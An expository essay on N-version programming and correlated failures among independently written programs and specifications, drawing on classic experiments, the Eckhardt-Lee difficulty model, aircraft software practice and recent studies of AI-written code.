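Ron and colleagues regard their result as the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with agents is useful. They note that 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. However, none of the eleven programs from one harness, OpenAI's Codex, failed, so a project that had happened to choose any one of them would have gained nothing by adding two more.

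### Other collections of AI-written programs

A single problem with one dominant fault is a narrow basis for judging AI authors in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The analysis excluded the solutions that failed any of three basic tests, about 41 per cent of the total.

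For each pair of faulty solutions to a problem, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one solution fails *a* of *T* tests and the other fails *b*, the expected number is *ab*/*T*. On ordinary inputs, 65.9 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, 71.8 per cent did.

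Combining solutions by majority vote raised the share that passed every test from 0.88 for one solution to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. This was less than half the improvement expected if the solutions had failed independently, and only about a quarter of it when they all came from the same model. Mixing languages helped a little and varying the prompt hardly at all. The best pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the best single model.

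These figures come from deliberately chosen tests, so they do not estimate how often the programs would fail in use. The study also did not use the strongest models available. The failures of the stronger models in the study overlapped less with those of other models, but repeated samples from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty solutions. In one problem, a program had to work out from the layout of a grid which values were connected. The 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the layout. Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity. Comparing the solutions could still reveal a problem, however, because the same mistaken idea produced different outputs.

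*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares programs written by people with programs written by language models. The researchers collected thousands of programs that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were in common use, and had 14 models write programs for the same three problems. They combined programs into two-program systems that failed only if both programs failed. This arrangement suits a safety shutdown that either program can trigger.

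The table shows how many times more reliable a pair was than a single program. Each row uses collections of programs with the same average failure rate.

| Problem and failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

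On both problems, a mixed pair did best. In the first problem, 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases were hard for people, whose programs failed them about 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 2.5 per cent for programs written by commercial models. Some mixed pairs on this problem did even better than they would have if their two programs had failed independently, because one program tended to succeed where the other failed.

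The largest of these gains may be unreliable. Almeida and colleagues reached such low failure rates by discarding the less reliable programs until nearly all that remained were perfect, so a handful of faults can determine the result. One combination for 3n+1 appeared to improve reliability by a factor of 2.9 million, when independent failures would give a factor of 100,000.

The third problem shows how programs written by different AI models can fail on the same test cases. It asks for the prime factors of a factorial, and people found most of its 99 test cases manageable. The commercial models had a failure rate above 20 per cent on 98 of them, and the locally run models on all 99. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models missed a constraint such as the exact output format. If so, many of the programs may have calculated the right numbers but given the wrong answer because the models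 missed the same instruction.

### From programs to specifications

All of these experiments had a way to decide which program was wrong. Knight and Leveson had their reference program, Ron and colleagues wrote a new one and checked it with 82 tests, and the contest problems had known answers. A specification has no such reference, because any reference formula would be one more specification of the same requirement, and its author could make the same mistake as the other authors.

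Testing against a reference program also assumes that the requirements document is correct. A student who faithfully implemented a bad requirement would have passed every test. Knight and Leveson removed ambiguities from their document beforehand, but specification authors often start from a sentence that nobody has checked, so their errors may overlap more than the programmers' did.

Some of the programmers' faults have no equivalent in temporal logic. For example, nobody can confuse an angle with its cosine in a formula whose basic statements are either true or false. But the student who forgot the 180-degree case had a clear sentence about points on a line and failed to work out everything it covered, and an author writing a formula could do that just as easily.

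For a project that compares specifications rather than voting, the relevant figure from these experiments is how often a second author repeats the first one's error. Knight and Leveson's data are more encouraging on this point than their z-statistic suggests. When a Virginia program failed, a randomly chosen Irvine program failed on the same input about 2.5 per cent of the time. That is thirty times the Irvine programs' usual failure rate, so a calculation that assumed independence would be badly wrong. But comparing the two programs would still have exposed about 97 per cent of the Virginia failures.

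The figure is much worse for the agents' programs. For each of the sixteen with identical failures, 15 of the other 47 programs failed on exactly the same inputs. If their wrong outputs also matched, a project that had one of the sixteen and picked its second program at random would have had a nearly one in three chance of finding no errors by comparing the two programs' outputs.

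## Why separate authors still err on the same cases

Knight and Leveson's students did not communicate, yet their programs failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), published a year before the experiment's results, gave a mathematical reason to expect this. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who have never met tend to fail on the hard ones.

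### The difficulty function

The model treats writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs people might write for the same specification. The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the chance that a program drawn this way fails on input x. If θ(x) is 0.3, 30 per cent of programmers would get x wrong.

Isolated programmers correspond to separate draws. For any given input, the failure of one program does not change the chance that the other fails, so both fail on x with probability

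θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

In use, nobody knows which input will come next. The chance that both programs fail is therefore the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, with each input weighted by how often it comes up. Write E for this average. By definition, the variance of θ is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]², so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the failure rate of an average program, so E[θ]² is the probability that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is the amount by which the average probability of failing together exceeds this. It is never negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value for every input that can come up. Eckhardt and Lee proved that, for any number of programs, isolated programmers produce independent failures on average only if every input is equally hard. They thought this unlikely in most applications.

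It may seem odd that failures can be independent on each input and dependent overall. Suppose an observer learns that the first program has just failed, but not on which input. The input is now more likely to be a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and colleagues give the size of the effect:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

An observer who already knew the input would learn nothing about the second program from the first one's failure.

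Eckhardt and Lee make the same point with two coins that don't affect each other. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 per cent of the time, and under another 60 per cent. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time instead of 25.

Shared errors matter even when failures are rare. In one hypothetical case, no programmer erred on about 99 per cent of inputs, and no more than 10 per cent of programmers erred on any single input. The average program failed twice in 10,000 runs. A project would need seventeen such programs to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, whereas a calculation that assumed independent failures would give five.

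### A worked example with five inputs

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with a system that can receive only five inputs:

| Input | How often it comes up | θ | Contribution to one program failing | Contribution to both failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
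| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

A program fails with probability 0.0058, and two programs fail together with probability 0.0037. If failures were independent, the joint probability would be 0.0058², or 0.0000336, which is 110 times too low. When the first program fails, the second also fails about 64 per cent of the time. Inputs 3 and 4 account for nearly all of the joint failures, although together they come up less than once in a hundred runs.

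These figures are averages over all the pairs a project might end up with. In the example, programmers can write only four programs. One of them, which they write 30 per cent of the time, fails only on input 5, where none of the others fails. A project that gets this program and one of the others therefore has two programs that never fail together. That happens 42 per cent of the time, but the project's team has no way of knowing whether it has such a pair.

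The AI agents that Ron and colleagues tested show the same unevenness. Their programs rarely failed, but sixteen of them failed on exactly the same inputs, and on those inputs θ was at least a third. The Rust programs had faults only in the two circle conditions.

An excess of shared failures is therefore not evidence that the authors copied from each other or that isolation broke down. Nogueira and colleagues calculated their expected overlap as if every test were equally hard. They knew this was untrue, so they analysed edge cases separately from ordinary inputs to limit the distortion. Tests within each group can still differ in difficulty, so the model predicts some of the excess they found even for independently written solutions.

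### The same calculation for specifications

The following invented numbers show what the model implies for specification authors. Suppose that 95 per cent of the situations a system meets are easy, and an author misjudges each with probability 0.01. The other 5 per cent are hard, and an author misjudges each with probability 0.6. All authors work in isolation. The table gives the share of situations that every author gets wrong, which comparing their specifications cannot expose.

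| Authors | Easy situations | Hard situations | Total | Total if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.95% | 3% | 3.95% | 3.95% |
| Two | 0.0095% | 1.8% | 1.81% | 0.16% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 1.08% | 1.08% | 0.006% |

The second author exposes 99 per cent of the first author's errors in easy situations but only 40 per cent of those in hard ones. After that, almost all the remaining errors are in hard situations, and each further author exposes 40 per cent of what is left. It would take seven authors to bring the share of situations that they all get wrong below the 0.16 per cent that independence predicts for two.

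Adding a third author turns up fewer new errors than adding the second did because the easy errors have already been found. The hard ones remain, so a commissioner who judges by the disagreements could underestimate how many errors are left.

Eckhardt and Lee show that in the hard situations, where θ is above 0.5 and most authors are wrong, a larger vote is more likely to give the wrong answer. In this illustration, a majority of three authors is wrong in 3.27 per cent of situations and a majority of five in 3.41 per cent. As the number of authors grows, the figure approaches 5 per cent, which is higher than a single author's error rate. If someone instead correctly judges every disagreement among three authors, the only errors left are in the 1.08 per cent of situations where all three agree on the wrong answer.

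### One misconception can spoil many situations

The difficulty function describes each situation separately, so it doesn't show which errors occur together. This matters more for specifications than for running programs, because someone who finds one error in a specification can use it to correct others.

In the illustration, the hard 5 per cent of situations might all come from a single misconception that 60 per cent of authors hold. They might equally come from a hundred unrelated misconceptions, each of which catches 60 per cent of authors. The expected share of hidden errors is 1.8 per cent either way, but the two projects would go very differently:

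- With a single misconception, both authors hold it in 36 per cent of pairs, and comparison shows nothing. In 48 per cent of pairs only one author holds it, and a single distinguishing trace is enough to bring it to light. In the other 16 per cent neither author holds it.
- With a hundred misconceptions, a typical pair shares about 36 of them and disagrees about 48. The commissioners may have to judge dozens of traces, and they will almost certainly be left with a faulty specification.

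The dock formulas are an example of the first kind. If the operator wants a full battery at every departure, Authors A and B are wrong about infinitely many traces, but one departure with a flat battery, where Author C disagrees with them, is enough to reveal the whole mistake.

How much that trace helps depends on how the author repairs the formula. Littlewood and colleagues suggest thinking of a fault as the set of inputs on which a program stops failing after a successful correction. An author who changes a formula just enough to reject the trace on the screen has corrected very little, while one who realises that the charge must last until departure corrects everything at once.

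Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, built a model with mistakes as its unit. Each possible mistake *i* has a probability *pᵢ* that a team makes it and leaves it in the finished program, and a share *qᵢ* of inputs that it spoils. Assuming that different mistakes spoil different inputs, the average failure rates are

One program: *p₁q₁* + *p₂q₂* + … + *pₙqₙ*

Both programs: *p₁²q₁* + *p₂²q₂* + … + *pₙ²qₙ*

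Each term in the second line is the matching term in the first multiplied by *pᵢ*, so the second total is at most the first total multiplied by the largest *pᵢ*. If only 10 per cent of teams make the most common mistake, two programs fail together, on average, at most a tenth as often as one program fails. This bound is far weaker than independence, but it does not require knowing θ for each input.

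For a comparison of specifications, the more useful result is the chance that two authors share no mistake at all, since comparison can then expose every error. If mistakes arise independently of each other, this chance is

(1 − *p₁²*)(1 − *p₂²*)…(1 − *pₙ²*)

If there were twenty possible mistakes and 10 per cent of authors made each one, only 12 per cent of authors would make none of them, but 82 per cent of pairs would have no mistake in common. Adding one misconception held by 60 per cent of authors would lower the share of such pairs from 82 to 52 per cent. Using a second author therefore works well against uncommon mistakes, even when there are many, but poorly against a single common one.

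Mistakes may not arise independently, because one conceptual error can lead to several. Popov and Strigini acknowledge this and suggest treating mistakes that always occur together as one larger mistake. In *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, Bishop (2015) checked the independence assumption against the 45 faults in Knight and Leveson's programs. If the faults had arisen independently and been equally common, about five of the 27 programs should have had no faults, and six had none. This is a good match, but the sample is small and the shared faults contradict the simplification that all faults were equally common.

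Bishop also used the model to explain a pattern in programs from a contest website. As researchers discarded the worst programs, the gain from pairing the rest at first grew about as fast as it would if the programs failed independently. It then levelled off, with a pair about 100 times as reliable as a single program. The model gives this result if about 1 per cent of one program's faults also occur in the other. Past that point, better authors would make fewer mistakes, but adding a second author would not improve reliability by a larger factor.

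### When something reaches both authors

Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When Does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, explain that having gone to similar schools and read the same books does not by itself invalidate the model's assumption that authors are separate draws. If all the available authors have the same blind spots, those blind spots make certain cases hard, and θ already includes their effect.

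What does break it is a chance event in a particular project that affects both authors. Suppose one author asks what a phrase in the requirement means, and a coordinator sends the answer to both. Until the coordinator replies, nobody knows whether the answer will help or mislead. Write θ_c(x) for the chance that an author is wrong about case x after receiving clarification *c*. For two authors who work in the same way,

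P(both wrong about x) = θ(x)² + Var(θ_c(x))

Here θ(x) is the average over all the clarifications the coordinator might send, and the variance measures how much the choice of clarification matters. The authors' errors on a single case are now dependent, even if all cases are equally difficult.

In the illustration's hard situations, a good clarification might lower each author's chance of error to 0.3 and a bad one might raise it to 0.9. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 0.6. But both authors are wrong in 45 per cent of these situations instead of 36, and errors that comparison cannot expose rise from 1.81 to 2.26 per cent of all situations.

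The same applies when one person compiles the list of propositions for all the authors, as in the comparisons of temporal formulas described earlier. A poor list makes the same cases harder for everyone. A shared teacher can also have this effect if a project could have hired authors from many courses but happened to hire both from the same one.

Salako and Strigini prove that when authors work in the same way, giving each a separate clarification does at least as well on average as giving them all the same one, if the odds of a good or bad clarification are the same. If two coordinators answered separately, the figure would fall from 45 per cent back to 36.

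Refusing to answer questions has no such guarantee. If each of two authors were wrong 80 per cent of the time in these situations without clarification, both would be wrong 64 per cent of the time, which is worse than with the shared answer. Boeing decided against writing diverse software for its 777 airliner partly because isolation would have restricted the communication between engineers that helps them catch errors in requirements. Salako and Strigini regard the choice as a trade-off, in which some communication may be better than either strict isolation or a single version.

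### Failures that coincide because of the task

Some inputs can be more difficult than others even when no programmer finds any of them confusing. In the follow-up to PODS, the reactor protection project, researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair of faults caused a coincident failure. Although their faults had little or nothing in common, some pairs did so far more often than independence predicts, and by nearly the same factor. Bishop reports that he and his colleagues traced this to *error masking*, which he and Pullen analysed in 1989.

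The output was a single bit that combined several conditions with "or". For example, a rule might shut a reactor down if the temperature is too high, the pressure is too high, or the coolant is too low. If a program gets the temperature condition wrong while the pressure really is too high, it still shuts the reactor down, which hides the error. The error appears only when all the other conditions are false. Both programs receive the same readings, so their errors become visible at the same moments.

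Suppose the other conditions are all false with probability P₀, and two programs make internal errors at rates *a* and *b*, independently of each other and of the other conditions. Then:

P(first visibly fails) = *a*P₀

P(second visibly fails) = *b*P₀

P(both visibly fail) = *ab*P₀

If failures were independent, the probability of a coincident failure would be *ab*P₀², so coincident failures are 1/P₀ times as common as expected. If P₀ is 0.1, they are ten times as common, whatever the values of *a* and *b*. This is why unrelated faults in the PODS programs produced the same factor.

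The difficulty function θ is zero when the other conditions hide the error and positive when they do not. This variation comes from the structure of the task. "And" combinations, maximum and minimum functions, and if-then choices can all mask errors in this way. The Launch Interceptor problem contains many "or" combinations, and Bishop estimates that masking could make coincident failures ten to a hundred times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently. He suggests that Knight and Leveson's experiment may therefore have been something of a worst case.

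Masking is only part of the explanation. The NASA programs did mostly arithmetic, which leaves little room for masking, yet they still failed together. In one case, two different faults in the code that detects broken sensors caused failures at the same time because both tended to show up when a sensor's status changed.

Temporal formulas can mask errors too. Any formula of the form `G(leave implies …)` accepts every trace in which the robot never leaves, whatever the author writes after "implies". Two authors who make unrelated mistakes in that part can be wrong only about traces in which the robot leaves, so their errors coincide more often than you would expect from their overall error rates. If the two formulas differ in meaning, a complete search will still find a trace on which they disagree, however rarely robots leave.

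### Difficulty cannot be measured for a new requirement

The model explains why independence fails, but a project cannot use it to work out how many errors its own authors share. To estimate θ for even one case, a researcher needs many separate attempts and the right answer. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, could apply the model because they had 36,123 programs for one specification from a contest website that marks each submission. A project with two or three authors and a requirement nobody has formalized before has no comparable data.

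θ cannot be inferred from the results, since authors tend to agree both where it is close to 0 and where it is close to 1. Past projects are only a rough guide, because θ depends on the authors and their methods as well as on the task. For this reason, Littlewood and Miller's later extension of the model gives each method its own difficulty function.

Popov and Strigini's bound requires less information, only an upper limit on the frequency of the most common mistake. But they warn that assessors know most about the kinds of mistake that are easy to detect. This gap in knowledge is worse for specifications, because a misconception that every author shares produces no disagreement and so never enters the record assessors would use to estimate the limit.

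## Faults in the requirement that all authors share

Isolated authors must still start from the same requirement text, because a difference between formulas for different requirements does not show that either author made a mistake. Any fault in that text can therefore reach every author. Engineers use the term *common-mode fault* for a single cause, such as a faulty requirement, that makes several versions fail together.

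### Ambiguous texts and wrong texts

The sentence "the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" is ambiguous. The three authors in the warehouse example understood it differently, so their formulas differed and the operator had a chance to clarify which meaning was intended.

Suppose the operator wants robots to wait for an 80 per cent charge but types "18 per cent", which is clear but wrong. Every author will formalize a limit of 18 per cent, so if their formulas are otherwise equivalent, nobody will ask the operator anything. The operator might happen to notice the mistake while answering a question about another disagreement.

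*Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* gives an example of a gap in a specification that comparing implementations does expose. The 2026 paper compares OAI and srsRAN, two implementations of a mobile-network standard. The standard has no rule for a message that names an inactive session. When such a message arrives, OAI frees one session, while srsRAN disconnects the device. An attacker who can inject a false session number could use this to disconnect a phone.

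Authors will not always disagree about an ambiguous text, however. If a share *r* of authors would choose one of two readings and the rest would choose the other, two isolated authors disagree with probability

2*r*(1 − *r*)

If a requirement can be read in two ways, the chance that two independent authors read it differently is 50 per cent when authors are evenly divided, but only 18 per cent when nine in ten prefer the same reading. If that popular reading is wrong, comparing the two specifications will usually miss the error, just as it would if the requirement were clear but wrong.

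### What the experiments found

In most N-version experiments, all the programmers worked from the same document. Researchers usually call this document the specification, but if it is written in ordinary language, it is a requirement in the sense used here.

An experiment at KFK, the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, produced three versions of a reactor shutdown program in three languages. Bishop reports that 12 of the 104 faults found came from the requirements document. Acceptance testing removed only 2 of these 12, compared with 84 of the other 92, so 10 of the 18 faults that remained came from the document. A likely reason is that testers who work out the right answers from a faulty document can make the same mistake as the programmers. In ten cases, two of the three programs had the same fault.

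The PODS reactor protection project simulated a normal development process (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1986). Experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland developed and tested their programs independently before running them against each other. Every fault this comparison found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five faults occurred in only one program, and two occurred in two. These counts exclude any fault that made all three programs give the same wrong answer.

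For the twenty NASA programs, Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, count a fault as specification-related if they could trace it directly to an ambiguity, error, misprint or omission in the English specification. One passage did not make clear that programs had to compute certain values even for sensors that had already failed. Fifteen of the twenty programs did not compute them, partly because the programmers did not know the application well enough.

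If a project had picked two of the twenty programs at random, there would have been a 55 per cent chance that both had this fault and a 39 per cent chance that exactly one did. So the fault was more likely to affect both programs than to make them differ. Even with three programs, there would have been a 40 per cent chance that all of them had it.

The requirement was also ambiguous about how many consistency checks must fail before a program looks for a faulty sensor, but this ambiguity was easier to expose. Seven programs began looking after two or three failures, and two others after one, two or three. Both readings were wrong, but comparing a program from each group on a case with one failed check could have revealed the problem.

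*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which counts the faults differently, judges only two of the seven shared faults difficult and attributes both to ambiguities. It estimates that comparing programs in pairs could have eliminated about 90 per cent of all the faults, but that comparing five programs at a time could have detected only four of the seven shared ones.

The UCLA experiment had better results. Its six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and only two of the 93 faults were shared and came from the specification. Bishop attributes one to illegible text and the other to a failure to act on a change in the specification. The researchers then improved their procedures. In the next experiment, at the University of Iowa and Rockwell, they found no specification-related faults after acceptance testing.

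These results suggest that a careful process can remove most ambiguities, but the experiments also differed in their problems, programmers and tests. The software engineer Derek Jones notes in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) that people often suggest the shared specification as a cause of shared mistakes, but he knows of no published study of the question. The KFK and NASA researchers did trace shared faults to their specifications. To measure how much the specification contributes, though, an experiment would need to give some teams a better one than others and keep everything else the same.

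The figures also provide little evidence about documents that are clear but wrong, because most of the tests used the document as the standard of correctness. NASA's final test was an exception because it used a simulated flight and equations for the aircraft's motion. It revealed no new specification-related faults in more than 900,000 runs. Most projects have no comparable check on what the people commissioning them want.

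### Answering the authors' questions

An author who notices an ambiguity can ask what the text means. In Avizienis and his colleagues' method, a coordinator who confirms a problem in the document sends a revision to every team and checks that they have acted on it. Bishop credits this procedure with removing specification-related faults earlier. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that such corrections are indirect communication between teams that are supposed to be isolated.

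As explained earlier, a shared answer can mislead every author at once. Whether it is worth sending depends on how reliable it is.

Suppose each of two authors would misread a passage with probability *r*, and that both will follow any answer they receive. Without an answer, both misread it with probability *r*². With an answer, both are wrong whenever the coordinator is. If someone correctly judges every disagreement, answering therefore leaves fewer hidden errors only when

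P(coordinator is wrong) < *r*²

If half of all authors would misread the passage, the coordinator has to be wrong less than a quarter of the time to do more good than harm by this measure. A coordinator who reads the same text and guesses is wrong with probability *r*, like any other author. Since *r* is larger than *r*² whenever authors are divided, such a coordinator does more harm than good. Coordinators should therefore take questions to the commissioners instead of interpreting the text themselves.

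Vouk and McAllister list confusion over the answers to programmers' questions among the causes of faults in the NASA programs. Changes to the specification also led to faults. At the start of one testing phase, all twenty programs had to add a call to a voting routine, and nine of them made the call or used its results incorrectly.

NASA's teams asked an average of 150 questions each, about 3,000 in total, and Bishop reports that the coordinator became overloaded. In the Iowa and Rockwell experiment, the average was 11. Bishop concludes that projects need a good document from the start. The difference between the experiments is consistent with that advice, but a document that draws few questions may still be unclear, because authors don't ask about ambiguities they haven't noticed.

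When an author asks about a passage in the requirement, a project could have each author write down how they would have read it before they see the answer. This would record any disagreement, and if all the authors had guessed wrong in the same way, the commissioners would learn about a shared error that comparing the finished specifications would have missed.

### Boeing and Airbus

Two aircraft manufacturers came to opposite conclusions about whether isolation was worth its cost. Boeing originally planned to write the software for the 777's primary flight computers in three languages. Hill (1997), who had been chief engineer for the aircraft's embedded software, writes in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* that Boeing decided after long study to use one Ada program, compiled for three different microprocessors. Hill adds that the timing of the decision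 actually raised Boeing's short-term costs.

One reason was to preserve the communication that helps engineers catch errors in requirements. Littlewood and colleagues, citing a 1998 paper by the Boeing engineer Y. C. Yeh, say this communication was between software engineers and system engineers. The different processors still gave some protection against hardware design faults.

Airbus chose diverse software for its A320, A330 and A340 families. One computer monitors another that runs different software, and both shut down if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. Another pair, with a different mix of software, then takes over. The aircraft's safety certification did not rely on this diversity. Littlewood and colleagues describe the diversity as an additional source of confidence in aircraft that depended on software more than any earlier civil aircraft.

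The 777 and Airbus designs protect against different mistakes. A coding error in the 777's common program can affect all three processors, while the monitoring computer on an Airbus may catch a coding error in the computer it checks. But if a requirement is wrong, both Airbus computers can implement it and produce matching outputs, so comparing them does not reveal the error. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in the diverse systems they reviewed, but they considered the evidence too limited to show how much diversity had helped.

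Boeing's argument is especially relevant to people who write specifications, because understanding what the system engineers want is most of their job. A project could still keep its authors apart by having each one question the engineers separately, much like the separate clarifications that Salako and Strigini analysed. This takes more of the engineers' time, but if they give the authors conflicting answers, the project learns that they haven't settled what they want.

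### When every version follows the wrong requirement

Bishop warns that too much reliance on software diversity may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". He accepts that N-version programming gives the specification more independent scrutiny, because several teams have to read it closely enough to build from it. But he expects this to reveal only inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions.

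That may be slightly too pessimistic. Vouk and McAllister observed that developers readily departed from the written document when they thought part of it was illogical or believed they had found a valid generalization. An author who knows about batteries might refuse to formalize a limit of 18 per cent, or assume that the operator meant 80. Either reaction, even from only one author, would bring the mistake to the operator's attention.

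This works only if the mistake is noticeable. If the operator had typed 70 instead of 80, the authors would have had no reason to object. Extra readers are most useful when they know something about the application, but even then they can only question a requirement, not determine what the commissioners wanted.

Bishop suggests using diversity at a higher level instead. With *functional diversity*, subsystems do an important job in different ways, so a mistake in one requirement does not necessarily make them all fail. The warehouse could add a battery monitor that calls a robot back whenever its charge will barely cover the trip to the nearest dock. The monitor would prevent many of the breakdowns caused by the 18 per cent limit, because its requirement does not concern when a robot may leave. Bishop still considers N-version programming viable where functional diversity is impractical and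 the requirements are well established, as in railway signalling.

A project can also give its authors a less detailed starting text. Littlewood and colleagues mention deriving diverse formal specifications from higher-level engineering requirements. If each warehouse author began with "robots must not run out of power in the aisles", they would never see the operator's typing mistake. But they would have many more decisions to make, and would probably disagree about some that don't matter. A mistake in the higher-level requirement would still affect them all.

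### When AI makes extra versions cheap

In June 2026 a paper about a drawing application started a discussion of these issues on a mailing list for system safety engineers. In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) describes using the AI model Claude to build five versions of the application in an estimated 120 to 160 evening hours. All five followed a specification of about 23,000 lines, and Hickey looked for differences in their behaviour.

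In one case, a user reduces a colour's saturation to zero, which makes it grey whatever its hue. Two versions then reset the hue, so a user who had been working with green got red when they raised the saturation again. Two others kept the green. The specification allowed both, and Hickey changed it to require that the hue be kept. In a similar case involving black ink, three of the four main versions discarded the user's colour and one kept it. Hickey chose to keep it, so a majority vote would have gone against his decision.

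Hickey found that adding a second version exposed most gaps in the specification, and that a third exposed some subtler ones. He gives no count of these. One developer directed all the versions, and changes passed from one to the next, so their authors were not isolated.

Hickey also reports that when a specification had several reasonable interpretations, the AI confidently picked one without mentioning the ambiguity. The NASA teams, by contrast, asked 150 questions each. If AI authors don't ask questions, a project depends more on disagreements between them to reveal ambiguities, and models with similar training may well pick the same interpretation. Hickey's remedy was to have the AI look for inconsistencies and missing details in the prose design before anyone wrote the specification.

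In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Jones (2026) told the mailing list that the issue of correctness had now shifted from the code to the specification. Tockey (2026) replied under the same title that the issue had always been in the specification, since code can only be correct with respect to one. Jones answered that it had been in both, but that errors in translating the specification into code would matter much less if AI models kept improving.

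Tockey also attributed many of the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs to boundary cases that the document left unspecified. This conflicts with Knight and Leveson's finding that the document did not cause the common faults. If they were right, a better document would not have prevented those faults.

Thomas (2026), in the same discussion, cautioned that Hickey made no claim of high dependability and that different AI models might share weaknesses. Chambers (2026), also writing to the list, was more optimistic. He could imagine people writing only a concept of operations, which describes how a system will be used, while a group of independent AIs reviewed all of the more detailed specifications. The AIs could check those specifications against the concept of operations, but a clear mistake in the concept would mislead all of them.

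Another way to deal with ambiguity is to forbid it. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language in which every function's specification must come with a proof that it is unambiguous. A language model then writes the code and proves that it meets the specification. The model therefore cannot choose what the program does, and any two correct implementations will behave identically, even if the specification is wrong. A second author could still reveal a mistake, but only by going back to the original requirement and writing a separate specification.

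## Cases that no author thinks of

The rule that a robot must not leave the dock until its battery is full usually makes sense, but not when the dock is on fire. An *omission* is a situation that matters to the intent but that no clause of the specification handles as the commissioners would want.

A formula accepts or rejects every trace, including traces of situations its author never thought of. Clauses written for other situations determine the result in those cases. Sometimes the result happens to be correct, and the omission does no harm.

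### The fire at the dock

Suppose a fire breaks out while a robot is charging, and the operator would want the robot to drive away at once. Write `fire` for "the dock is on fire in this state". The three formulas from the warehouse example treat a fire like this:

| What happens | Trace | A, B and C | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot escapes before its battery is full | `{fire} {fire, leave} {}` | all reject | would accept |
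| The robot stays in the burning dock | `{fire} {fire} {fire, full}` | all accept | would reject |

All three authors are wrong about both traces, so neither is a distinguishing trace. None of the formulas contains `fire`, so a fire cannot change which traces they accept.

Suppose a fourth author, D, does think of fires and writes `(not leave) W (full or fire)`. B's and D's specifications agree on every trace without a fire, so any trace that distinguishes them must contain one. The software might return `{fire, leave} {}`, and the operator would see at once what B had left out.

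One author who thinks of the case is therefore enough, but a project may need many authors to get one. If 5 per cent of authors would think of a fire, two isolated authors have about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them does, and it takes 14 to make the chance better than even. If the project fixed the list of propositions in advance and left out `fire`, D can't write the formula at all.

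D's formula permits the robot to escape but does not require it to, so, like the other three authors' formulas, it wrongly accepts the trace in which the robot stays in the burning dock.

### Do separate teams leave out the same things?

Authors probably share omissions more than any other kind of error. If the requirement doesn't mention a situation, every author starts without it, and the difficulty function for that situation may be close to 1. But no published study appears to have counted the cases that all authors left out when they wrote formal specifications in isolation, and the nearest evidence comes from spacecraft and hospitals.

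Errors in spacecraft software provide some evidence of how common omissions are. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined 87 safety-related errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's, all of which engineers had found during integration and system testing. Requirements were the most common source, according to Prokop's summary in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*. However, a requirements error is not necessarily an omission.

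Prokop reports that NASA teams collected 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace, in which software behaved unexpectedly. The teams judged that adding code could have prevented 22 of them. They thought the projects could not reasonably have foreseen the situation in nine of those 22, but could have in the other 13. For example, the computers of F-22 fighters crashed when the aircraft first crossed the International Date Line in 2007. In 2015 a SpaceX rocket failed after launch, and its Dragon capsule might have survived if the command to open the parachute had still been valid.

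These judgements were made in hindsight, as Prokop acknowledges, and almost any accident then looks preventable by some extra line of code. The incidents also don't show whether a second author would have thought of the missing case.

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked two hazard analyses against reports of real incidents. Two separate teams in the same English hospital trust had each listed what could go wrong when staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, and 17 appeared on both lists.

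Neither team listed that a patient might miss a dose. The trust's database contained 22 relevant incidents from three years, and nine were of kinds neither team had foreseen. Seven of those nine were missed doses, the failure staff reported most often.

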